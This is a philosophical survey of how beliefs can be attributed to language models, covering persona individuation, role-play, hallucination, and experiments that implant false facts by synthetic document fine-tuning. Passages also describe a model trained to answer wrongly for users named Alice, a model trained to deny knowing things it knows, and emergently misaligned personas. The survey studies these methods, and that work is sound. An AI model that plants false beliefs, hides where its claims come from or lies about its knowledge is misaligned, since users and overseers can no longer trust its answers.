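Beliefs are in one way easier to attribute to a model that can converse than to an animal. Davidson doubted that we could attribute precise beliefs to a dog, and Ludwig illustrates the difficulty with a dog called Rover who is barking up an oak. Nothing Rover does seems to settle whether he thinks that a cat went up the tree or that a furry animal with whiskers and pointed ears did. An interpreter can ask a language model as many questions as it takes to distinguish such beliefs.

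But the answers are useful only if the model holds them true, which Davidson's interpreter could detect from the start. They must also come from the same believer as the mistake. If a model gives correct facts about Australia as an assistant, then names Sydney as the capital while writing a schoolboy's lines in a story, the assistant's answers don't supply the shared beliefs needed to attribute an error to the schoolboy.

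## Decide what is being interpreted: the model, the conversation or the character

The schoolboy's answer doesn't count against the assistant because the two are different subjects. Other cases are less clear. Suppose someone has three conversations with the same language model:

- In conversation A, the user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers "Canberra".
- In conversation B, the user mentions, falsely but believably, that Australia has just moved its capital to Sydney. When the user later asks for the capital, the assistant answers "Sydney".
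- In conversation C, the user requests a story about a schoolboy who gets every capital wrong, and the schoolboy answers "Sydney".

If the subject is the set of weights behind all three conversations, it has contradicted itself, but if each conversation is a separate subject, A and B only disagree. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the *individuation problem*, the problem of deciding which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that it arises even for someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction.

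| Subject | Conversations A and B | Conversation C |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One subject contradicts itself | The line is part of a story, so it shows little about the capital |
| Each conversation | Two subjects disagree, and B is mistaken | As above |
| The assistant persona, across conversations | One subject holds contradictory beliefs in different places | The line is not the assistant's |
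| Each character in a conversation | Two assistants disagree, and B's is mistaken | The schoolboy may be a further subject, with a false belief |

An interpreter will find contradictions that no subject holds if they pool the outputs of several subjects, and will miss real ones if they split a single subject into several.

### The weights and the hardware

*The Pando Problem* describes the view that all conversations running on the same weights belong to one individual, and calls it probably the most common view in AI safety. The view is attractive because the shared weights explain why a model gives the same answer in nearly every conversation, such as "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital.

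According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects this view for three reasons. A model in this sense is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. The last reason matters most to an interpreter because the principle of coherence requires a largely consistent subject, and the same weights can produce an astronomer character in one conversation and a flat-earther in the next. An interpreter could attribute to the weights, at most, the few beliefs that show up in almost every context.

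Hardware is a worse candidate. One chip often processes many users' conversations at once, and successive replies in a single conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California. An interpreter who chose one server as the subject would mix fragments of different users' conversations.

### The conversation

A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which remains a single cart that a customer can rely on even though machines around the world implement it.

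Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversational history of the one before. If a service switches models partway through a conversation, the thread continues but the virtual instance doesn't. Congdon doubts that even threads are fine-grained enough. In principle, a service could alternate between two models at every token, and he expects that the result would still read as one coherent speaker, though he hasn't tried it.

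Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists through a conversation. He sees each step as a separate computation, connected to the next only by the transcript and the similarity of the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks how *attention* works. For every token it processes, the network computes and stores two kinds of vector (lists of numbers), called keys and values. The keys work like an index, and the values hold the information indexed. At each later token, the network forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and draws on the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin call these links *attention streams*. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of them (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

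Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," a representation of "rabbit" became active before the new line began. Attention then carried that representation forward until the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The example shows that more information passes between steps than Birch allows, but the same weights could recompute the stored vectors from the transcript. Services usually do this when a conversation moves to another server. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this happens and treat the recomputed vectors as a faithful reconstruction of the same states. A different model given the words "His hunger" would build different states and might plan to end the line on "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models hosts two minds, and so prefer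 the virtual instance to the thread. An interpreter who agrees cannot use answers from before a change of model as background for interpreting a mistake made after it.

A conversation gives the interpreter little text from which to learn a subject's beliefs, and each question changes the context for the next. But the interpreter can copy the conversation many times at the same point and ask each copy one question, which nobody can do with a person.

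### The persona

A virtual instance can also become inconsistent when its character changes partway through a conversation. People often write to Chalmers to report that a conscious being has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. This being, which he calls "Aura", seems to have beliefs and projects that the ordinary assistant lacks.

Interpretability researchers can now track such changes inside the network. A *persona vector* is a direction in the space of a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, extracted such vectors by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to display a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activations when it was prompted to suppress that trait. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

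Lu and colleagues then mapped whole characters by having three open models play 275 roles and averaging each role's activations into a single point. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, while Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama 3.3 70B needed nineteen. The direction that accounts for the most variation runs from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. In a conversation designed to bring out Aura, Qwen's activations drifted steadily away from the teacher and librarian end. When the researchers prevented them from drifting past a threshold, the Aura behaviour disappeared.

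In a small experiment of their own, Beckmann and Butlin took an Aura conversation and altered the stored keys and values for the assistant's past turns, leaving the transcript unchanged. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original keys and values, and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a model partly recovers its current character from its own earlier states.

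Two more candidates follow from this research. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts into the Aura persona contains two minds, one after the other. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the machinery in a running model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. On this view, someone who loses their account and coaxes Aura back in a new conversation has found the same Aura.

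The instance-persona view picks out subjects whose behaviour makes sense to an interpreter. Its main difficulty is that a new persona starts with access to everything the old one said and planned. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his skull, also kept his memories, and most people regard him as one person who changed.

The model-persona view has to explain how one mind can believe in conversation A that Canberra is the capital and in conversation B that it isn't. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is limited because a person who learns that the capital has moved gives up the old belief, whereas nothing that happens in B affects A. An interpreter can sensibly attribute to the shared persona only what its conversations have in common,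 and should attribute B's new belief only to the instance in B.

The view also requires personas to have boundaries, so that there is a fact about whether two conversations contain the same persona. The evidence for such boundaries is good for the default assistant but only partial for Aura and for the "evil" persona of *emergent misalignment*. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to express malicious views on unrelated subjects.

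### The character that user and model sustain together

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the subject being interpreted is a character outside the model. In their view, this character arises from the exchange between user and model, in which each predicts the other, and it can have beliefs of its own.

Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the game by attributing desires to the Queen. He can predict it just as well by attributing to Roberta a desire to keep the game going and some beliefs about the Queen. The second explanation needs only the two players' minds instead of four, and it still works when a player breaks character. So the Queen has no mind, even though Callum can predict the game by treating her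 as if she had one.

With a chatbot, they argue, nobody corresponds to Roberta, because the underlying model has no unified psychology apart from the characters it produces. The character also differs from Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because it does not exist only in the user's imagination. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to arrive at the same predictions about Wilson, but two users who predict that a chatbot will refuse a request can find out whether they are right.

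Keeling and Street offer this as a plausible case for anyone who accepts an interpretivist view like Dennett's, not as a proof. The case depends heavily on Roberta not existing. Interpreting the character also creates a practical problem, because an interpreter who talks to the character helps to produce it. In conversation B, for example, the user supplied the belief that an interpreter would then attribute. One safeguard is to have several people ask the questions, or to use a neutral script.

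### The role-play view

Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the role-play view in 2023. They described a language model as simulating a range of possible characters that narrows as the text grows. We can say that Hamlet believed Claudius was behind the curtain without attributing that belief to the actor, and they proposed talking about chatbots in the same way. In their view, though, a chatbot has no actor with goals of its own behind the character, so it is "role play all the way down". Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, note that Shanahan has since suggested that some dialogue agents may be best interpreted as having attitudes.

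Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more detailed version in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting what people write requires modelling their beliefs and aims. Post-training then refines one of these characters, "the Assistant". On this account, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like someone who would give it. That would explain emergent misalignment, because a programmer who slips security holes into code is probably malicious. It would also explain why the effect goes away when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

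Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the model does. At one extreme, the model could be an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, and at the other, a neutral simulator with no aims. One of their experiments shows why this is hard to settle. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability puzzle for heads and a program for poisoning a city's water for tails. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the version that had only been pretrained typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect what the model writes for the user, either because the model shares those preferences or because the Assistant's traits leak into whatever the model writes.

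Another of their examples shows how the choice of subject can determine whether a statement is sincere. A model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The denial is true if Bob is the subject, but if the subject is the whole model, it is denying that it has information it does have.

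Berger and Dung classify such views by each view's interpretation of a model's outputs, its claims about the model's internal workings, and how much of the model's behaviour it covers. Berger and Dung include the "stochastic parrot" view for contrast, although it doesn't involve role-play.

| View | What the outputs are | What happens inside | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | Repeated patterns without meaning | Next-token prediction, with no mental states | All behaviour |
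| Simulator (Shanahan and colleagues) | The behaviour of simulated characters | Next-token prediction, with no mental states | All behaviour |
| Persona selection (Marks and colleagues) | The behaviour of simulated characters | Representations of the characters' mental states; the model may or may not have its own | Left open |
| Situational role-play | Sometimes a performance, sometimes the model's own action | Different processes in the two cases | Some behaviour |

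### Playing a believer and being one

When an actor playing Aristotle says that the sun goes round the earth, the line is evidence that the actor believes Aristotle would say so, not that the actor believes it. Playing Aristotle convincingly requires knowing something about him. If a model is like an actor, what it says in a role is mainly evidence of what it believes about the role.

A character's false statements are harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. The line reads the same either way, so the interpreter has to find out what the author says outside the story about the temperature at which water boils.

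Chalmers distinguishes role-playing a character from *realising* it, which means actually having the character's mental states. Berger and Dung report that he ties the difference to persistence. If a model never drops a character, calling its behaviour a performance doesn't help predict it. How much persistence realising a character requires is an open question.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how firmly models hold on to a character's beliefs. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an invisible "aether". They presented such a statement as something the model had said and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model then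 judged whether the first stood by the claim.

After training on 300 question-and-answer examples in character, Llama 3.3 70B answered as the character 98% of the time when asked about its identity. But it defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also accept. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised the figure for false beliefs to 62%. The researchers also trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on the 300 examples raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

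The lighter training seems to have produced a model that plays the character without holding its beliefs. The challenge is an imperfect test of this, because a sincere Victorian might also back down on hearing that many experts disagree. The comparison with true statements helps, since the same character gave way much less often when challenged on those in the same way. Emergently misaligned models are more puzzling. The Llama version defended 56% of a different set of false statements, which included denials of historical atrocities, but only 35% of ordinary truths. That is a kind of commitment, but an interpreter shares little background with a subject that gives up truths more readily than falsehoods.

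Berger and Dung see two obstacles to any such test. A perfect role-player would behave just like a system that was not role-playing, and "role-play" is such a loose term that it can explain almost any result. They recommend stating in advance which version of the role-play explanation is being tested and what it predicts, and then examining what the behaviour responds to. They designed this approach for cases of apparent deception, but it also suits belief. An assistant that believes what it says should change its answer when it gets new evidence about the world, whereas one playing a part should change its answer when it learns something new about the character. If the user in conversation B produces an official notice that Canberra is still the capital, the assistant should change its answer. In conversation C, the same notice should not change the schoolboy's answer, but learning that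 he has just won a geography prize should.

An internal state that tracks truth could also help, if it stayed the same whichever character was speaking. Berger and Dung think such a state would count against the view that everything a model does is role-play. The evidence so far is mixed. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change in such states under ordinary role-play, but Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for true and false that varied with the character. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that ordinary roles are shallow and sit on a deeper persona, so both results could be right.

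### Choosing a subject and testing the choice

Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs are too dependent on context to be worth calling psychological states if one instruction to play a villain can reverse them. An interpreter can answer that the instruction introduced a new subject, the villain, and that the assistant's beliefs are unchanged. But an interpreter who introduces a new subject whenever two answers conflict will never find a contradiction or a mistake, and charity will then rule out no interpretation. Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for subjects that are coherent and easy to predict without dividing the system too finely, as Beckmann and Butlin report.

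*The Artificial Self* holds that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent places to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. An interpreter may therefore choose any of them, but should choose before seeing the answers. One procedure is:

1. Name the subject, for example "the default assistant in this version of the model, in any conversation" or "the assistant in conversation B after the user's third message".
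2. Decide which outputs are the subject's own. For the default assistant, this leaves out dialogue written for characters, quotations, and anything the model writes in the user's turn. Treat those as indirect evidence at most.
3. Check that the subject agrees with the interpreter on plain matters related to the belief in question.
4. Change things that should not affect the belief, such as the wording, the language, the person asking and the topic discussed beforehand.
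5. Separately, change the evidence about the world and the cues about which character is speaking, and note which of these alters the answer.
6. If the agreement and the disputed answer both survive step 4, attribute the belief to the subject named in step 1. If they don't, name a narrower subject and test it on new conversations.

Suppose the default assistant answers "Canberra" in 97 of 100 new conversations on varied topics. The interpreter can attribute the belief that Canberra is the capital to the assistant persona, and should not add three more subjects to explain the other answers. If 100 copies of conversation B answer "Sydney" 95 times, place the parliament there, and switch to "Canberra" when shown the official notice, the mistaken belief belongs to the instance, and the user's false remark explains it. If "Sydney" appears only in the schoolboy's lines, and the model answers "Canberra"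 as soon as the user steps outside the story, the interpreter has reason to attribute the mistake only to the schoolboy.

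## Sort a model's false statements into mistaken beliefs and other failures

Suppose an interpreter has chosen the default assistant as the subject, and the assistant states in a new conversation that Sydney is the capital of Australia. There are at least four possible explanations:

- False belief: the assistant believes that Sydney is the capital.
- Different concept: it means something else by "capital", such as "largest city", and what it means is true.
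- No settled belief: it has no view about the capital, and "Sydney" is a guess.
- Insincere or in-character speech: it is deceiving the user, following an instruction or playing a part.

A single answer is consistent with all four explanations. To choose between them, the interpreter has to ask more questions, varied so that the explanations predict different answers.

### The sorting procedure

1. Collect the false statement, along with the whole context that produced it, including any instructions from the developer.
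2. Repeat the question in about ten paraphrases that add no hints, each in a new conversation. Include the plainest wording.
3. Question the neighbouring facts. Choose questions that a subject with a different concept would answer differently from us.
4. Change the incentives and the framing. Make wrong answers costly, change who is asking, and ask for a decision that depends on the capital.
5. Choose the explanation that best fits all the answers.

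| Explanation | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | New incentives or framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same error | Mostly agree with ours | Error persists |
| Different concept | Same apparent error | Disagree in a regular pattern | Apparent error persists |
| No settled belief | Answers vary | Mostly agree with ours | Subject hedges or declines to answer |
| Insincere or in-character speech | Same error while the framing lasts | Whatever suits the purpose or the part | Error often disappears |

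Step 2 may end the inquiry. If the assistant answers "Canberra" to nearly every paraphrase, its first answer was a slip, and it believes the truth. People make similar slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this example to explain errors that a model makes on one wording of a question but not on another. They also found that about ten paraphrases are usually enough to classify an error, since the labels from ten agreed well with those from thirty.

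For step 4, the interpreter could give one point for a right answer, deduct three for a wrong one and give none for "I don't know". If *p* is the chance of being right, answering scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. A subject that firmly believes Sydney is the capital should still answer, while one that is guessing should decline. The test assumes that the model wants the points and can tell when it is guessing, so a model that answers may still have no settled belief.

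A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. If Alice carried out steps 2 and 3 herself, she might find errors everywhere and conclude that the model knew very little, even though a user with another name would get correct answers. Smith and colleagues would still hesitate to say that the model was trying to deceive Alice, because it may only have learned to give wrong answers when her name appears.

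They recommend testing closely related situations that differ in what the model has reason to believe, and seeing how its behaviour changes. But a new prompt can change the belief the interpreter is trying to measure. In conversation B, for example, the user said that Australia had moved its capital, so "Sydney" was probably an honest answer even though the same model answers "Canberra" elsewhere. An interpreter who changes the framing should therefore avoid supplying information about the capital.

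### The Sydney case in numbers

Say that nine of the ten paraphrases produce "Sydney" and that 18 of 20 answers about neighbouring facts agree with ours. To see how strongly this favours a false belief, the interpreter needs to know how probable each kind of answer would be under each explanation. The following chances are made up for illustration:

| Explanation | Chance that a paraphrase repeats the error | Chance that a neighbouring answer agrees with ours |
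|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Different concept | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No settled belief | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A subject that uses "capital" to mean "largest city" will name Sydney as Australia's capital as consistently as one that falsely believes it is. But it will also disagree with us about the capitals of Canada, Turkey and the United States, so its chance of agreement is lower. A subject with no settled belief about Australia's capital can still know the related facts, but it will name Sydney less consistently.

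A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If the answers are independent, each one multiplies the ratio by its own factor. In the comparison between a false belief and a different concept, the paraphrases make no difference because their chances are the same. Each neighbouring answer that agrees with ours contributes 0.9/0.4, and each that disagrees contributes 0.1/0.6:

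(0.9/0.4)^18 × (0.1/0.6)^2 ≈ 60,000

In the comparison with no settled belief, the neighbouring answers make no difference and the paraphrases decide:

(0.9/0.4)^9 × (0.1/0.6) ≈ 250

The evidence therefore seems to favour a false belief by about 60,000 to 1 over a different concept and 250 to 1 over no settled belief. If these were the only three possible explanations and were equally probable at the start, the probability of a false belief would now be 99.6%.

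### Why the real evidence is much weaker

The calculation treats every answer as independent evidence, but the answers are correlated. "What is Australia's capital?" and "Which city is the capital of Australia?" share most of their words, so whatever produces "Sydney" in response to one will probably produce it in response to the other. If all ten paraphrases were certain to get the same answer, the last nine would add no evidence, and the likelihood ratio from the paraphrases would be only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Neighbouring answers are also correlated, since a model may have learned many of them from the same encyclopedia articles.

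A standard formula roughly estimates the loss. If every pair of *n* answers has correlation *r*, the *n* answers carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.44, therefore count as about two independent answers, and the twenty neighbouring answers, with a correlation of 0.16, count as about five. Shrinking the evidence in proportion reduces the ratio of 60,000 to about 16 and the ratio of 250 to about 3. From the same starting point, the probability of a false belief falls from 99.6% to about 72%.

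The interpreter can reduce the correlation by varying the questions. Ten rewordings in English provide less evidence than a few questions in different languages and a few tasks, such as addressing a letter to the Australian parliament or planning a tour of the world's capitals. The neighbouring questions must also distinguish between the explanations. A model will probably agree that Australia is a country whatever it means by "capital", so that answer contributes a factor close to 1, while its answer about Canada is much more informative.

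These data also don't help rule out role-play. A character written to be ignorant of only this fact would repeat the error and get the neighbouring facts right, each with a probability of about 0.9. The likelihood ratio between the false belief and the role would then be 1, however many questions of this kind the interpreter asked. Only step 4 can distinguish the two, and it should include the tests for role-play described earlier.

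### Hallucinations and fabricated citations

Researchers call many of a language model's false outputs *hallucinations*. Fabricated citations are a well-known example: a model cites a plausible book, article or court case that does not exist. The word covers several of the failures in the table, and its definition varies. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error.

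*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January. A model that gives a new date each time has no settled belief about the birthday, so none of the dates expresses a mistaken belief. In May 2025 the researchers also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Because those answers came from different models, they don't show that any one model lacked a settled belief.

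Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both stages of training. Their argument about pretraining compares producing a true statement with recognising one. They consider a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and show how to use any language model to sort them. The model's rate of producing errors must then satisfy, roughly,

rate of producing errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassifying statements,

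minus two corrections, which are small when the possible errors far outnumber the valid responses and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Nothing about a person reveals the date of their birth, so a model that has never read it can hardly do better than chance at recognising the true date. Its misclassification rate is then near 0.5, and the bound says that a model of this kind will nearly always be wrong when it produces a birthday. The researchers also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

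Post-training could teach the model to output "I don't know", but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance, so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare the resulting guesses to students' bluffs in an exam. The comparison is useful to an interpreter because a student can write down a date in the hope of a mark without believing it.

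An earlier method detects answers of this kind automatically. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. The method has four steps:

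1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the *entropy* of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of a group. This is 0 if every answer has the same meaning, and rises as the probability spreads over more meanings.

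With natural logarithms, nine "Sydney" answers and one "Canberra" have an entropy of about 0.33, and ten different birthdays have an entropy of about 2.3. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% when entropy was calculated from the exact wording.

High semantic entropy is good evidence that a subject has no settled belief. Low entropy is less informative, because it is compatible with knowledge, a false belief, a different concept or a consistent lie. The errors most likely to be false beliefs are those a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with these.

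Newer work shows that a model can make an error confidently and repeatedly even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They found questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then looked for harmless changes to the prompt that produced wrong answers. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, and the high-certainty errors were more consistent across prompts than the others. An interpreter who used only the prompts that cause the error would probably attribute a false belief to the model. Asking the plain question in step 2 guards against this.

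Kim and colleagues go further and count a single correct answer as proof that the model can access the knowledge. They call an error a *semantic illusion* if any paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, and a *confabulation* if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an answer that changes arbitrarily. The Sydney error is a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues' rule because one paraphrase in ten produced "Canberra", but the calculation above favoured a false belief.

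The conflict is mostly about what a single correct answer shows. If a model had an independent 10% chance of outputting "Canberra" for each paraphrase of a question, it would do so at least once in ten paraphrases 65% of the time, and at least once in thirty 96% of the time. The label would then depend largely on how many paraphrases the interpreter tried. Kim and colleagues accept that more testing can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Their rule is useful for deciding how to repair a model, since the methods they tested corrected semantic illusions far more often than confabulations. An interpreter deciding what the model believes should look at how often it gives the correct answer, and especially at whether it uses that answer in other tasks.

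Fabricated citations don't prove that language models have no beliefs at all, though people sometimes treat them as proof. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this kind of inference the "Performance–Existence Fallacy". Young children make things up and refuse to defend what they say, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. This answers an argument against belief, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs. A model that invents a birthday has no belief about that birthday, and the interpreter has to test its beliefs about other matters separately.

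### Implanting false facts

An interpreter usually has to guess why a model makes a natural error. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a false claim and training a model to accept it. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they write a description of a world in which the claim is true. Another model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers train the model under study on these as if they were ordinary text.

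Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts this way, mostly one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. For each fact they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts fall into four classes:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
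- False but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The researchers measured *generality*, or how far the model uses the implanted fact beyond direct questions about it. One implanted fact was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents used the false facts in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false.

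They also measured *robustness*, or how well the belief withstands scrutiny. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact. In a third, another model argued against the fact for four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, and the trained models often argued back, citing details from the synthetic documents. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on its belief in six implanted facts.

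The amount and variety of training text mattered. Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For one egregious fact, the rate of belief on open-ended questions was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

Putting a false fact into the model's instructions gave a very different result. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the best one. The prompted models did well on generality, but often gave up the fact when challenged. Models told to *pretend* that the fact was true also did well on ordinary questions and poorly when told to examine their own reasoning. The trained models' different results are evidence that they were not just pretending. The comparison also shows that a test of belief needs a control. *How can you tell if you've instilled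 a false belief in your LLM?* argues that a measure of belief gives a false positive if putting a false fact in the instructions is enough for a model to score highly on it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appeared between special tags in its instructions. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the tags or instructions as its source. The original model, Qwen3-8B, often acted on the false facts but almost always said where they came from. On simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. Training on documents about 100 other facts raised the rate to 0.65, and training on documents about 10,000 raised it to 0.86.

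The trained model was still easier to talk out of a fact than models trained on that fact alone. Further training that penalised any mention of the source raised the score on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training also makes the score harder to trust. An interpreter can treat "the provided facts say" as a sign that a model is following an instruction instead of reporting a belief, but the absence of such phrases shows very little once developers have trained the model never to output them.

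### Do implanted beliefs spread the way holism predicts?

Holism says that beliefs depend on one another for their content. If that is right, implanting one false belief should also change some of the beliefs around it. If the new belief conflicts with many old ones, we should expect wider changes, instability, or doubt about whether the subject still has that belief.

The egregious facts fit this prediction well. A model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse-cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The law conflicts with much else that a model has learned, since planets could not keep stable orbits under an inverse-cube force, whereas the golfer's decision affects few other facts. Under the sorting procedure, the physics model has no settled belief about gravity across the two tasks. An interpreter might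 instead attribute two contradictory beliefs to the model, which different tasks bring out. Davidson allows this if the beliefs are kept apart.

The way the training works also fits holism. Slocum and colleagues compared training on synthetic documents with a method that edits a single association in the model, such as the link between cakes and a temperature. The edited models often picked up one consequence of a fact and missed the rest. Synthetic documents work better when they are more varied. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as a model trained on varied documents, but did much worse on the tests of wider consequences.

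The same results could also be explained by how often each topic appears in the training data, which contain a great deal of text about the inverse-square law and little about the golfer's decision. Training a model on the egregious facts therefore has to override more contrary text. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before training accounted for around 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. That probability could be low because the claim conflicts with many other beliefs, or just because the opposite claim appears often in the training data. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing two facts that appear equally often in the training data, one with many consequences and one with few. If holism is right, the first would be harder to replace.

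*What happens when you train models on false facts* measures the spread to neighbouring beliefs more directly, in two smaller Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. For each implanted claim, the experimenter had a language model generate 20 related statements that the claim would make more likely, and checked them by hand. A truth probe (a classifier trained on a model's activations) then estimated the probability that each Llama model assigned to each statement. The table shows the average change in these probabilities after training.

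| Implanted claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: the claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes need frozen butter and other odd methods | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The results of arithmetic depend on where you are | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The post concludes that models "maintain coherent belief structures rather than isolated associations". That is too strong for the larger model, whose probabilities for the related statements rose in only one case out of three. In the cake experiment, its probability for the claim rose by 0.38, while its probabilities for the related statements hardly changed. A committed holist could say that the larger model had not really acquired the belief about cakes, but a holist who says this whenever the related statements don't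 change has given up the prediction that related beliefs change together.

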